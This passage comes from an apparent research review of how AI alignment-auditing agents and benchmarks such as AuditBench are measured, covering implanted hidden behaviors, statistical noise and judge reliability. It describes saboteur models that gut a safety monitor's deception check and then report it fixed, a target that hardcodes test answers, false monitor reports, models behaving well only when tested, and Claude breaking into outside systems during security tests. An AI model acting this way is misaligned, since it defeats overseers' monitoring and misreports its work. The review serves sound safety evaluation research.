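| Default agent's success rate | About 37% | 35.5% |
| Best tools | Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion, both above 50% | All three scaffolded tools, from 51.6% to 58.0% |

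The default agent's success rate fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Scaffolded tools performed best both times, so the error doesn't seem to have produced the main result. The experiments were still worth repeating, because half of the targets had gone through the faulty training and nobody could have known in advance whether the mistake helped some tools more than others. For instance, a target that writes users' messages unprompted might give a chat agent some of the clues that user sampling is supposed to provide.

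The error also shows that scoring can miss correct discoveries. Some targets had a strange behavior that their developers didn't know about, but the judge gave credit only for the implanted one. An agent that spent its time documenting the invented user messages would have lost the game even though its finding was correct. Similarly, a fuzzer that finds a new bug in one of Magma's programs gets no credit for it, because the bug has no canary. Llama also has habits that predate the researchers' training, so some of the "wrong" guesses in AuditBench may be accurate.

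### An audit with innocent models

Every target in AuditBench has something to find, but the blind test that Treutlein and colleagues described in January 2026 included two benign models alongside three saboteurs.

All five were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with additional knowledge about Anthropic's internal work. The saboteurs had learned to undermine that work, for example by deleting data or giving unhelpful answers, but not to hide their sabotage from auditors. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It replaced the code that looked for deception with functions that found nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

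Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

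One of the benign models, while acting as a monitor, had produced a clearly false report of what it observed. Bowman looked for further evidence of sabotage and found none. In a real audit, he would have investigated further, so an auditor can spend extra time on a benign model even when the verdict is correct.

Without Bowman, the auditing agent identified only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. It had gathered clear evidence against the other two, and the judge had almost always scored those individual transcripts correctly. But the agent left the evidence out of its overall report, and the average scores didn't show it either.

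An average can hide this kind of evidence. Suppose a model commits obvious sabotage in 20 of 2,000 conversations, scoring 9 out of 10 in each, and behaves slightly badly in the rest, scoring 3. Its average is 3.06, and a benign but erratic model could score the same. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The test therefore includes a small comparison between the agent alone and the agent with a person. It shows that reading selected transcripts can correct an audit whose summary missed what mattered. A simple rule, such as ranking models by their 20 worst transcripts instead of their average, might have given some of the same benefit. That baseline would be useful to try before concluding that an audit needs a person.

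The choice of benign models also affected the difficulty. Both had been through extra training and behaved worse than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that average scores would have easily exposed all the saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the public version. But an auditor who flagged every model that scored worse than the public version would have flagged all five, including the two benign ones. Benign models are most useful when they have been through the same kind of training as the saboteurs, so that the auditor can't succeed just by noticing that a model has been altered.

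### What each study compared

None of these experiments ran two separately developed auditing agents on the same targets with the same limits. AuditBench comes closest, but it compares different tools used by one agent. Its results are therefore more useful for improving an agent than for choosing between two.

The studies also differ in what they used as a baseline and in whether an auditor could lose by raising a false alarm:

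| Test | Baseline | Could it detect false alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| Human auditing game | A team with chat access only | No, there was one target and it had a hidden objective |
| Investigator | Single runs, compared with combined runs | No, it used the same target |
| Evaluation builder | No rival method for the 88% figure | Yes, each evaluation had to distinguish an altered model from an ordinary one |
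| Red-teaming agent | No rival method for the result of 7 out of 10 | No, a person sorted the transcripts |
| AuditBench | The same agent with chat only | No, every target had an implanted behavior |
| Overt-saboteur test | The agent without a person | Yes, but with only two benign models |

AuditBench does not penalize wrong guesses. An agent that submits one correct guess and nine false accusations gets the same score as one that submits only the correct guess. This is reasonable if a person will check all ten guesses, but it favors tools that produce many loosely supported suspicions. A tool that helped the agent rule out false leads could make it much more useful without raising its success rate.

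The ten guesses also make it hard to judge how good the default agent's 35.5 percent is. An agent could submit the same ten guesses every time without ever contacting the target. Its guesses could include flattery, excessive deference, self-promotion and emotional manipulation, which are all familiar chatbot faults and correspond to behaviors in AuditBench. If the judge accepted those four guesses and rejected the other six, the agent would succeed on four of the 14 behaviors, or 29 percent of the time.

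The real default agent doesn't necessarily work this way. It has good evidence for the flattery it reports, because the target flatters it constantly. An agent with any of the tools could also make the stock guesses, so they can't explain why some tools did so much better than others. But scoring the guesses alone would show how much of each success rate requires an investigation. None of AuditBench's 13 configurations includes an agent that only submits stock guesses, although it would be the easiest baseline to run, since the same list would work for all 56 targets.

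## Are the differences between auditing agents larger than the noise?

Some of the differences are larger than the noise. On AuditBench, the best tool's lead over plain chat is too large to be luck, but most of the smaller gaps could disappear or reverse on a new set of behaviors. The intervals, standard errors and p-values given here for AuditBench and for Anthropic's agents were calculated for this report from the published totals.

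### Seven behaviors out of ten

Anthropic's red-teaming agent found seven of ten implanted behaviors. If those ten are a sample of all the behaviors the agent might have to find, 70 percent is only an estimate of its true success rate.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If an agent finds seven of ten behaviors, the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent, so the agent might miss most behaviors or hardly any. An agent with a true rate of 35 percent would find seven or more only about 2.5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 93 percent would find seven or fewer about as rarely. If the agent found 28 of 40 behaviors, also 70 percent, the interval would still run from about 53 to 83 percent.

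Ten behaviors are also too few to show that another agent is better. If a second agent found all ten, the two agents would differ only on the three behaviors that the first one missed. If the agents were equally good, one of them would find all three and the other none a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25. To get below 0.05, the second agent would have to find six behaviors that the first missed and miss none that the first found, which is impossible because the first missed only three.

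The evidence on false alarms is weaker still. In the test with three saboteurs and two benign models, the human auditor flagged neither benign model, but with only two such models, the 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 84 percent.

### Did Petri's transcripts make the agent worse?

AuditBench has many more runs. The default agent, which could only chat with the target, succeeded in 35.5 percent of its 896 runs. With Petri's transcripts, the agent succeeded in 30.9 percent of another 896. If every run is a separate piece of evidence, the standard error of the difference is:

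√(0.355 × 0.645/896 + 0.309 × 0.691/896) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The 4.6-point gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.04. A researcher could report that reading Petri's transcripts significantly harms the agent.

But the 896 runs cover only 14 behaviors, with 64 runs each, and runs on the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as fuzzing five harnesses five times each and counting them as 25 independent runs.

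The effect of the transcripts also varied widely between behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the default agent identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs, and the agent with Petri's transcripts did so in 41. When the target's behavior was withholding information that might help someone harm animals, the count fell from 60 to 37. These changes are far too large to be due to chance in the individual runs.

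The overall result therefore depends heavily on which behaviors the benchmark includes. The percentages correspond to 318 successes for the default agent and 277 for the agent with Petri's transcripts. If AuditBench had contained a second behavior like deference instead of the animal-welfare one, the agent with the transcripts would have had six more successes than the default agent.

A better calculation treats the change in each behavior's success rate as one data point and measures how much the 14 changes vary. The paper gives exact counts for only two of the behaviors in this comparison and plots the rest, but those two are enough to set a minimum for the variation. The success rate rose by 37.5 points for deference and fell by 35.9 for animal welfare. The other 12 rates must have fallen by an average of 5.5 points to produce the overall result.

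The standard deviation of the 14 changes would be smallest, at 14.6 points, if each of those 12 had fallen by exactly 5.5 points. Dividing by the square root of 14 gives a standard error of 3.9 points, which raises the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.26. Those 12 changes surely varied, so the true standard deviation, standard error and p-value are higher.

With a standard error of 3.9 points, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of nearly 4, so this result doesn't show that the transcripts are harmless.

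Someone who cares only about AuditBench's 56 models can use the smaller standard error of 2.2 points, because it treats the behaviors as fixed. But auditors want to know which tool will work on a model whose problems nobody knows yet. For them, the 14 behaviors are a small sample, as seven programs are for someone choosing a fuzzer.

### More behaviors or more runs?

The two sources of chance can be separated with a formula:

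Variance of the average difference = σ_d²/K + 2σ_w²/(K·r)

- K is the number of behaviors.
- r is the number of runs of each configuration on each behavior.
- σ_d is the standard deviation, across behaviors, of the true difference in success rate between the two configurations.
- σ_w² is the variance of a single run's result on one behavior. A run scores 1 or 0, so this is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p, and it can't exceed 0.25.

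The first term accounts for variation due to which behaviors happen to be in the benchmark. The second accounts for random variation between runs, and is doubled because both configurations have it. The standard error is the square root of their sum.

The observed standard deviation of at least 14.6 points includes random variation between runs, which can contribute up to 8.8 points when each configuration has 64 runs per behavior. Because variances add, subtracting this contribution leaves a variance of 14.6² − 8.8², or about 135, and its square root gives a σ_d of about 12 points.

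That still assumes, unrealistically, that 12 behaviors changed by the same amount. An assumed σ_d of 20 points is more plausible. It would mean that those 12 changes were typically about 17 points from the average, less than half as far as the change in deference was.

With σ_d at 0.20, σ_w² at its maximum of 0.25, 14 behaviors and 64 runs, the first term is 0.00286 and the second 0.00056. The standard error is 5.8 points, and most of it comes from the choice of behaviors. The same assumptions show what a larger experiment would achieve:

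| Behaviors | Runs per behavior | Total runs per configuration | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64 | 896 | 5.8 points |
| 14 | 128 | 1,792 | 5.6 points |
| 14 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.3 points |
| 28 | 64 | 1,792 | 4.1 points |
| 28 | 32 | 896 | 4.5 points |
| 56 | 16 | 896 | 3.6 points |

Doubling the number of behaviors cuts the standard error by almost a third, whereas doubling the runs barely reduces it. Spreading the existing 896 runs over 56 behaviors would reduce the standard error even more.

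A run on a new behavior would need no more computing time than a repeat run on an existing one, but each new behavior in AuditBench also requires training four new models. The new behaviors also have to differ substantially from one another. Ten variations on flattery would probably respond to a tool in the same way, so they would add much less information than the formula predicts.

Small gaps would still be hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 4.6 points, researchers would need about 180 behaviors with 64 runs of each configuration.

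### Which tools clearly beat chat?

The best tool was scaffolded text completion, which succeeded 58.0 percent of the time, 22.5 points more than chat alone. If σ_d is again 20 points, that difference is nearly four standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.002. Since this was the best of 12 tools, a cautious reader might multiply the p-value by 12, but it would still be only about 0.02.

The tool's effect may vary more between behaviors than the assumed 20 points. But a lead of this size would still be significant on its own unless the observed changes had a standard deviation of about 39 points or more.

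The other two scaffolded tools led chat by 17.7 and 16.1 points, about three standard errors each. So there is good evidence that all three beat chat. There isn't good evidence that text completion is the best of them, because its lead over the second-placed tool was 4.8 points, about the same as the doubtful Petri gap.

Steering the target toward honesty showed the clearest sign of harm, with a success rate of 22.3 percent, a little over two standard errors below chat. With 12 tools, one such result could be luck, but this one has a good explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steered targets often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which led the agent to investigate false leads.

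Without the helper model, prefilling, user sampling and text completion all had success rates within one point of chat's. This is weak evidence that the techniques are useless, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. If using the tool raised the success rate by 15 points, the average over all runs would rise by only 5, which is probably too little for this experiment to detect. Looking only at runs that used the tool wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent may use it mainly when already stuck.

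The best tool's lead is also an average over training methods that gave different results. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of targets trained on invented documents. The overall average implies that it succeeded in only about 31 percent of runs on targets trained on conversations. On the conversation-trained targets that also received KTO, the stronger training against confessions, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

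This is probably because text completion has the target continue plain text, which is also what the document-trained targets learned their behavior from. AuditBench implants behaviors in only two ways, so we can't tell from the standard error how well the tool would do on a model that acquired its behavior in another way.

### A surprising result among 672

On one target that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the sparse autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.015, which would be fairly good evidence if this were the only comparison.

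But AuditBench has 12 added tools and 56 targets, so there are 672 tool-target pairs to compare with chat. Even if no tool had any effect, chance could produce up to ten differences this convincing. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00007 for each comparison. If chat succeeded once in 16 attempts, a tool would need at least 13 successes in 16 to meet that threshold.

The sparse autoencoder's result falls well short of significance after the correction, but the results for the activation oracle and two of the scaffolded tools, which each had 14 or 15 successes on the same target, remain significant. The p-value for 14 successes against one is about 0.000007, well below the corrected threshold.

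The activation oracle's result also held up when the researchers repeated their experiments. In the March version, Sheshadri and colleagues reported success rates for this behavior of 88 percent with the oracle and 0 percent with chat. The later counts were almost the same, at 14 out of 16 with the oracle and 1 out of 16 with chat. A repeat is better evidence than any correction to the first result, because by then the researchers were no longer choosing the most striking of 672 comparisons.

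The sparse autoencoder may still have helped, since its features prompted the agent to ask about policy, which a count of successes doesn't capture. However, this target was one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, so the tool may do worse on a target they had never tried. Across the whole benchmark, they concluded that sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target.

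Counting wins can mislead too. On document-trained targets with the weaker training against confessions, the activation oracle beat chat on eight of 14 behaviors. A fair coin comes up heads at least eight times in 14 tosses about 40 percent of the time. The size of the oracle's best results is much stronger evidence in its favor than its number of wins.

### How much agents vary from run to run

AuditBench's 16 runs per target are unusually many, since one run per task is common in other kinds of agent research. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much relying on a single run matters for coding agents, using SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported software problem. The study ran all 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in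 all.

The best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. One agent averaged 23.9 percent, with scores from 21.4 to 26.4. The highest and lowest of ten results that follow a bell curve are usually about three standard deviations apart, so a typical score was closer to the average than these ranges suggest. Even so, a team that ran an old and a new agent once each could easily mistake luck for an improvement of two or three points.

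Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each word. Repeated runs of the same agent differed even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, because of small effects such as rounding errors and the way the software groups requests. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions. For much the same reason, fixing a fuzzer's random seed doesn't make its runs repeatable.

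An auditing benchmark with 56 targets is noisier than a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. If a team ran two AuditBench configurations once on each target, the difference in their scores could have a standard error of up to about 9 points from run-to-run randomness alone.

An average also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds reliably. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate ordinary desktop software. In ten attempts at each task, a strong agent solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once but only about 36 percent every time.

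Repeated runs can help one auditing agent more than another even when both have the same success rate. Suppose one agent finds the same half of the behaviors in every run, while another has an independent 50 percent chance of finding each behavior in each run. Both have a success rate of 50 percent, but after three runs the first will still have found only half of the behaviors, while the second will have found 87.5 percent on average.

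Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared agents task by task instead of pooling all the runs. One of their methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the tasks by how much the number of successes changed, then compares the total rank of the improvements with that of the declines. On AuditBench, the same test would use 14 changes, one per behavior, so 64 runs on flattery would not count as 64 independent results.

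Pairing results this way can reveal changes that look small on average. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell only from 70.2 to 67.5 percent. But the number of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 20, a statistically significant drop.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating from images how far away galaxies are. The agents had to find and operate specialized models for these tasks. The study varied five parts of the agent's setup together: the information it received, how it reasoned, how strongly it was prompted to check its work, its time limit, and the size of its underlying model. This gave 432 configurations per task, each run five times.

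In 42 percent of configurations, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18 percent for a set of astronomy questions to 72 percent for predicting how RNA molecules fold. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. That number is specific to their tasks and the differences they wanted to detect, so it doesn't apply to an auditing benchmark where the tools may be only a few points apart.

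Their other findings may matter more for auditing. The information given to the agent affected its results more than the time limit or model size, and extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. If the same is true of auditing agents, a better description of what to look for could help more than a new tool. A ranking of tools at 25,000 tokens also might not hold at 100,000.

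### How much depends on the auditor and the judge?

AuditBench used the same auditor model and the same judge throughout, so its results can't show how much either one matters. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied both. They developed SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of models in languages or sectors that have no suitable benchmark. An auditor model questions the target about a fixed set of scenarios, and a judge rates the severity of any failure. SimpleAudit averages these ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

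The researchers tested it on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. The target models came in three sizes, each in a normal version and an "abliterated" one, modified to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models of several sizes acted as auditor and judge, and the researchers ran each combination ten times.

They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from each role, using a statistic called partial η². It divides the variation due to one role by the sum of that variation and the variation that none of the roles explain. The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They don't have to add up to 1, because each value's denominator leaves out the variation due to the other two roles.

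The partial η² values are easier to compare after dividing each by one minus itself, which gives the variation due to each factor relative to the unexplained variation. The results are 1.08 for the target, 0.39 for the auditor and 0.33 for the judge. The auditor and judge combined therefore caused about two thirds as much variation as the target, even though some targets were deliberately unsafe. Adding a frontier model as auditor and judge raised the auditor's unconverted partial η² to 0.39 and lowered the judge's to 0.18.

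The judge's influence matters less when the same judge scores every target. If a strict judge takes ten points off every model, the differences between models stay the same. Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between judges was a uniform shift like this, though they did not measure how much. Judges can also make errors that don't cancel when models are compared. The smallest judge model missed or rated as minor 44 percent of the severe failures that the frontier judge identified.

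Changing the auditor could change how the target models compare. A weak auditor doesn't test the targets hard enough to expose their faults. When the frontier model was the auditor, even the safe models scored so low that the differences between them largely disappeared. Two auditing agents built on different models may therefore get different results because of those models, regardless of what their tools or instructions contribute.

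Gautam and colleagues are also too optimistic in concluding that ten runs determine a score to within about one point. They drew random subsets of the ten runs and compared each subset's average with the average of all ten. For the normal targets, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But those nine runs make up nine tenths of the ten-run average, so the two averages can hardly differ. For independent runs, this overlap is enough to reduce the difference from 8.3 points to 0.9.

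A new set of ten runs would typically miss a model's true average by about 2.8 points, and the true difference between two such models by about 3.9. An error of 3.9 points is uncomfortably large for a tool meant to detect differences of 5 to 20 points. Using more scenarios should reduce it. With 36 scenarios, the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 and 5.0 points for two of the models tested, compared with roughly 11 points implied by the results on eight scenarios.

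Finally, the researchers ran Petri on the same scenarios and targets, which comes closer than AuditBench to comparing two separately developed auditing tools. They used a statistic equivalent to Â12 to measure how well each tool distinguished normal targets from abliterated ones. The statistic was at least 0.89 for SimpleAudit with every suitable combination of auditor and judge, and above 0.99 for Petri, using its score for "concerning" behavior.

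Petri's higher figure doesn't show that Petri is the better tool. Gautam and colleagues wanted to know whether any of Petri's 38 scores would work and presented one that did, whereas SimpleAudit has only one overall score. With its largest local model as auditor and judge, SimpleAudit also reached between 0.98 and 1.00. Both tools were close to the maximum, so the task was too easy to show which was better.

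## Do implanted behaviors and judge scores stand for real misalignment?

Implanted behaviors and judge scores only partly stand for real misalignment. Even if a team ran AuditBench with a thousand behaviors and learned each tool's success rate to within a percentage point, it wouldn't know whether the winning tool is the best at finding problems that nobody put into a model on purpose. More runs can't help if the measure, such as a judge's score, is a poor proxy for what auditors care about. Fuzzing researchers ran into the first problem with LAVA's artificial bugs and the second with code coverage.

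### The same behaviors, trained in differently

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of AuditBench's 14 behaviors in four ways, so their results show how much the training method affects the auditing agent's success. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from invented documents and had the weaker training against confessing it (SFT). It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behavior from conversations and had the stronger training (KTO). This 29-point gap is larger than any tool's advantage over plain chat.

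On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none did much better. The white-box tools, which examine or alter the target's internal activity, show most clearly how a conclusion can depend on the training method:

| Behavior learned from | Training against confessions | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Up 6.7 points |
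| Conversations | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The smaller changes could easily be noise. Even so, a team that built only the first group would have reported that looking inside a model helps an auditor, and one that built only the last would have reported that it doesn't.

One likely reason for the difference is that the documents describe the behavior. A target trained on them has learned a statement about itself that it can reveal, while a target trained on conversations has only learned to act that way. A problem that wasn't implanted may come with no such description. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles future models, so they advise testing tools on several kinds.

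### Traces of the training

Researchers implant behaviors by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can make the behavior unrealistically easy to discover by examining the model's internal activations.

They ran a model on 10,000 pieces of web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its internal activity over the first five tokens. The difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". When they added an amplified version of it to the model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about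 how to bake a cake.

They then gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5 and had it investigate 33 fine-tuned models. With five prompts per model, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of them. An agent that lacked the information but could send 50 prompts identified the subject for 39 percent.

Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. A tool that reads these traces could therefore rank first on a benchmark of implanted behaviors yet find nothing in a model whose problems came from ordinary training. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the traces, although some models then learned the false facts less well.

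This may explain part of AuditBench's pattern. Its document-trained targets learned from documents that were all about one behavior, while half of the other targets' training conversations were ordinary. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a tool that isolates the largest change fine-tuning made to a model's weights. On AuditBench, the tool did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained targets but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the ordinary conversations may not be the whole reason.

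### Targets that state their own bias

Even an auditor who can only talk to the target may depend on a quirk of how researchers made it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* ("model organism" is the usual name for a model with an implanted behavior). They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases when answering exam questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

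The training taught the models which answer to pick but not how to justify it. The researchers then asked each model to reason step by step, and measured how often, when it gave the biased answer, its reasoning openly used the bias. Separately, an auditing agent investigated each of 163 models three times, and a judge graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. When the agent could only question the model, its success had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how often the model's reasoning openly used the bias.

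An auditor that mostly reads explanations could therefore do well on targets that mention their biases and badly on targets that act on a bias without mentioning it. A benchmark's average score depends on the proportion of each kind, and nobody knows the right proportion.

The correlation of 0.79 between how much a model talks about its bias and how easily the agent finds it is weaker evidence than a sample of 163 models would normally provide. It seems to pool all three biases, because Wang and colleagues use it to explain why the agent found the race bias most easily, then gender, then age. If models with the race bias also talked about it most, differences between the three groups could produce much of the correlation, even if talkativeness made little difference among models with the same bias. The researchers also caution that their results on realism and auditing are correlations and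 don't establish a cause.

They propose checking each model for realism before using it in an experiment. The model should show the behavior, keep the original model's knowledge and ability to chat, and have normal-looking reasoning and internal activity. Some published models do poorly by these standards. In one collection, the models' written reasoning scored only 46.7 percent as natural as the original's.

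The effect of realism on an audit isn't consistent enough to correct for. A tool that reads a model's internal activity found more of the race bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat.

Fixing one kind of unrealism can also cause another. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data to hide the traces of fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues mixed in ordinary chat data, their models' reasoning became easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up the chat data's formatting. The mixing didn't help hide traces either, because these models had almost no readable traces to begin with.

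They had more success moving a trained model's weights partway back toward the original model's. One model with the age bias chose the biased answer about as often with 80 percent of the weight change as with all of it, and its other abilities recovered as they kept less of it.

### The case for implanted behaviors

The main argument for implanted behaviors is that nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing the answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to know them when the behavior arose by itself. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems, and announced three incidents in July. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts only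 in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple filter had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Before August, Anthropic could not have known from the first search's results that the search had missed a quarter of the known cases, because it had no list to compare them with. The larger search could at least be checked against four known incidents, but four is a very small test, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

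A benchmark of natural misbehavior would also share Magma's problem with old bugs. It could include only misbehavior that someone had already found, so it would favor auditors that resemble those that found it. Researchers can instead implant a behavior that no existing tool detects, and they can repeat the experiment with a model that lacks the behavior.

Failures on implanted behaviors are probably more informative than successes. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their targets are easier to audit than models whose problems are more spread out across their training. If so, an agent that misses a behavior in AuditBench has little chance of finding a subtler version in a real model. A success may only mean that the agent found an artifact of the training used to implant the behavior.

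### Informative tools that don't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also needed a quicker measure than a full investigation, because running the agent for every small change to a tool was impractical. They used two tests. In one, a model read a tool's output once and made ten guesses about the target's behavior. In the other, a judge was given the true behavior and decided whether each piece of output would reveal it or at least point an auditor toward the right subject. The tool passed on a target if at least a tenth of the pieces met that standard.

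Some tools produced useful evidence by these standards but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

The agent used its tools poorly and often ignored plain text completion. It succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs when it had this tool and was tested on the document-trained behaviors that it reliably uncovered with the scaffolded version. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

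Summaries of Petri's conversations distracted the agents that read them. These agents questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of their runs, they used the questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The agents with summaries sometimes missed behaviors that a few ordinary questions would have exposed.

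Agents sometimes saw relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the secret, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

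The second quick test hides this last difficulty because its judge knows the answer. A feature about programming formats stands out in a long list only to someone who already knows that the target cheats on programming tests. Coverage has a similar limitation, since a fuzzer must reach a bug to trigger it but often reaches the bug without triggering it.

The gap isn't a fixed property of white-box tools. Minder and colleagues' agent turned internal evidence into correct answers very well, though it ran on a stronger model and its targets had unusually clear traces. Quick tests are a reasonable way to discard designs that produce only noise, but they can't establish that one tool will help an agent more than another.

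### What a judge's score can be trusted for

Judges do two different jobs in these experiments. In an auditing game, the judge compares a guess with a known answer, which is fairly easy, and the choice of judge may not matter much. Minder and colleagues had three models from three companies score the agent's conclusions and found no credible difference between their grades.

When the judge scores a transcript for worrying behavior, it has no correct answer to compare the transcript with. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults that earlier research has found in AI judges. Their verdicts can change with the wording of their instructions, and they can favor longer answers or text they wrote themselves, be miscalibrated, or make things up. The paper notes that judges can still come close to human levels of agreement, and its software lets researchers test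 a particular judge before relying on it.

A judge that is equally harsh on every agent doesn't distort a comparison between them, but one that prefers length would favor whichever agent produces longer transcripts. Running the experiment a hundred times wouldn't remove that bias, and would only make a wrong ranking look more certain.

Fifty worrying transcripts may all show the same flattery, much as thousands of crashes can come from one bug, so an agent can raise its count by repeating a conversation that worked. False flags also inflate the count. At the 0.6 percent error rate of AuditBench's detector for invented user messages, an audit with 2,100 transcripts would produce about 13 false flags. If the target had misbehaved in only five transcripts, most of the flags would be mistakes.

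### When a wrong guess is right

False alarms are hard to count in an auditing game because a target can have real quirks that aren't on the researchers' list, as with the invented user messages. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the corrected models and found that the models sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts, such as the number of parameters in the fictional PRISM-4.

But we can't assume that most unlisted findings are real. Of the strange behaviors that the AI search found in AuditBench's original transcripts, the researchers could reliably reproduce only the invented user messages. The others appeared in less than 1 percent of about 17,000 further attempts. Resampling is a useful check, but a rare behavior can still be harmful, since one that appears in a thousandth of conversations would appear about a thousand times in a million.

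The same difficulty arises for tools that look for errors in benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five language models search 50 bioinformatics tasks for defects. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 issues that experts had independently identified. Tu and colleagues did not count the models' other reports as false alarms, because the experts could have missed something. On another benchmark, the method had found 12 defects that several rounds of human review had missed, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Tu and colleagues therefore treat the share of reports that match a known list as a measure of agreement, not of how many reports are correct.

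AuditBench doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so it rewards guessing. In real use, false alarms could easily outnumber discoveries. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden problem, and an auditor catches 58 percent of them, the success rate of AuditBench's best tool. If it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the benign models, it will flag about 12 models correctly and 98 incorrectly. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would flag about 12 correctly and 10 incorrectly. AuditBench can't distinguish these two auditors because it has no benign targets.

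### METR's doubts about a reassuring report

These problems limit what anyone can conclude when an audit finds nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior generally. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on how the current models were trained, and on an alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that some of this evidence makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

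Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but a much weaker one if they could all fail for the same reason. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them could mislead the alignment assessment, and earlier models could have misled earlier assessments in the same way. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

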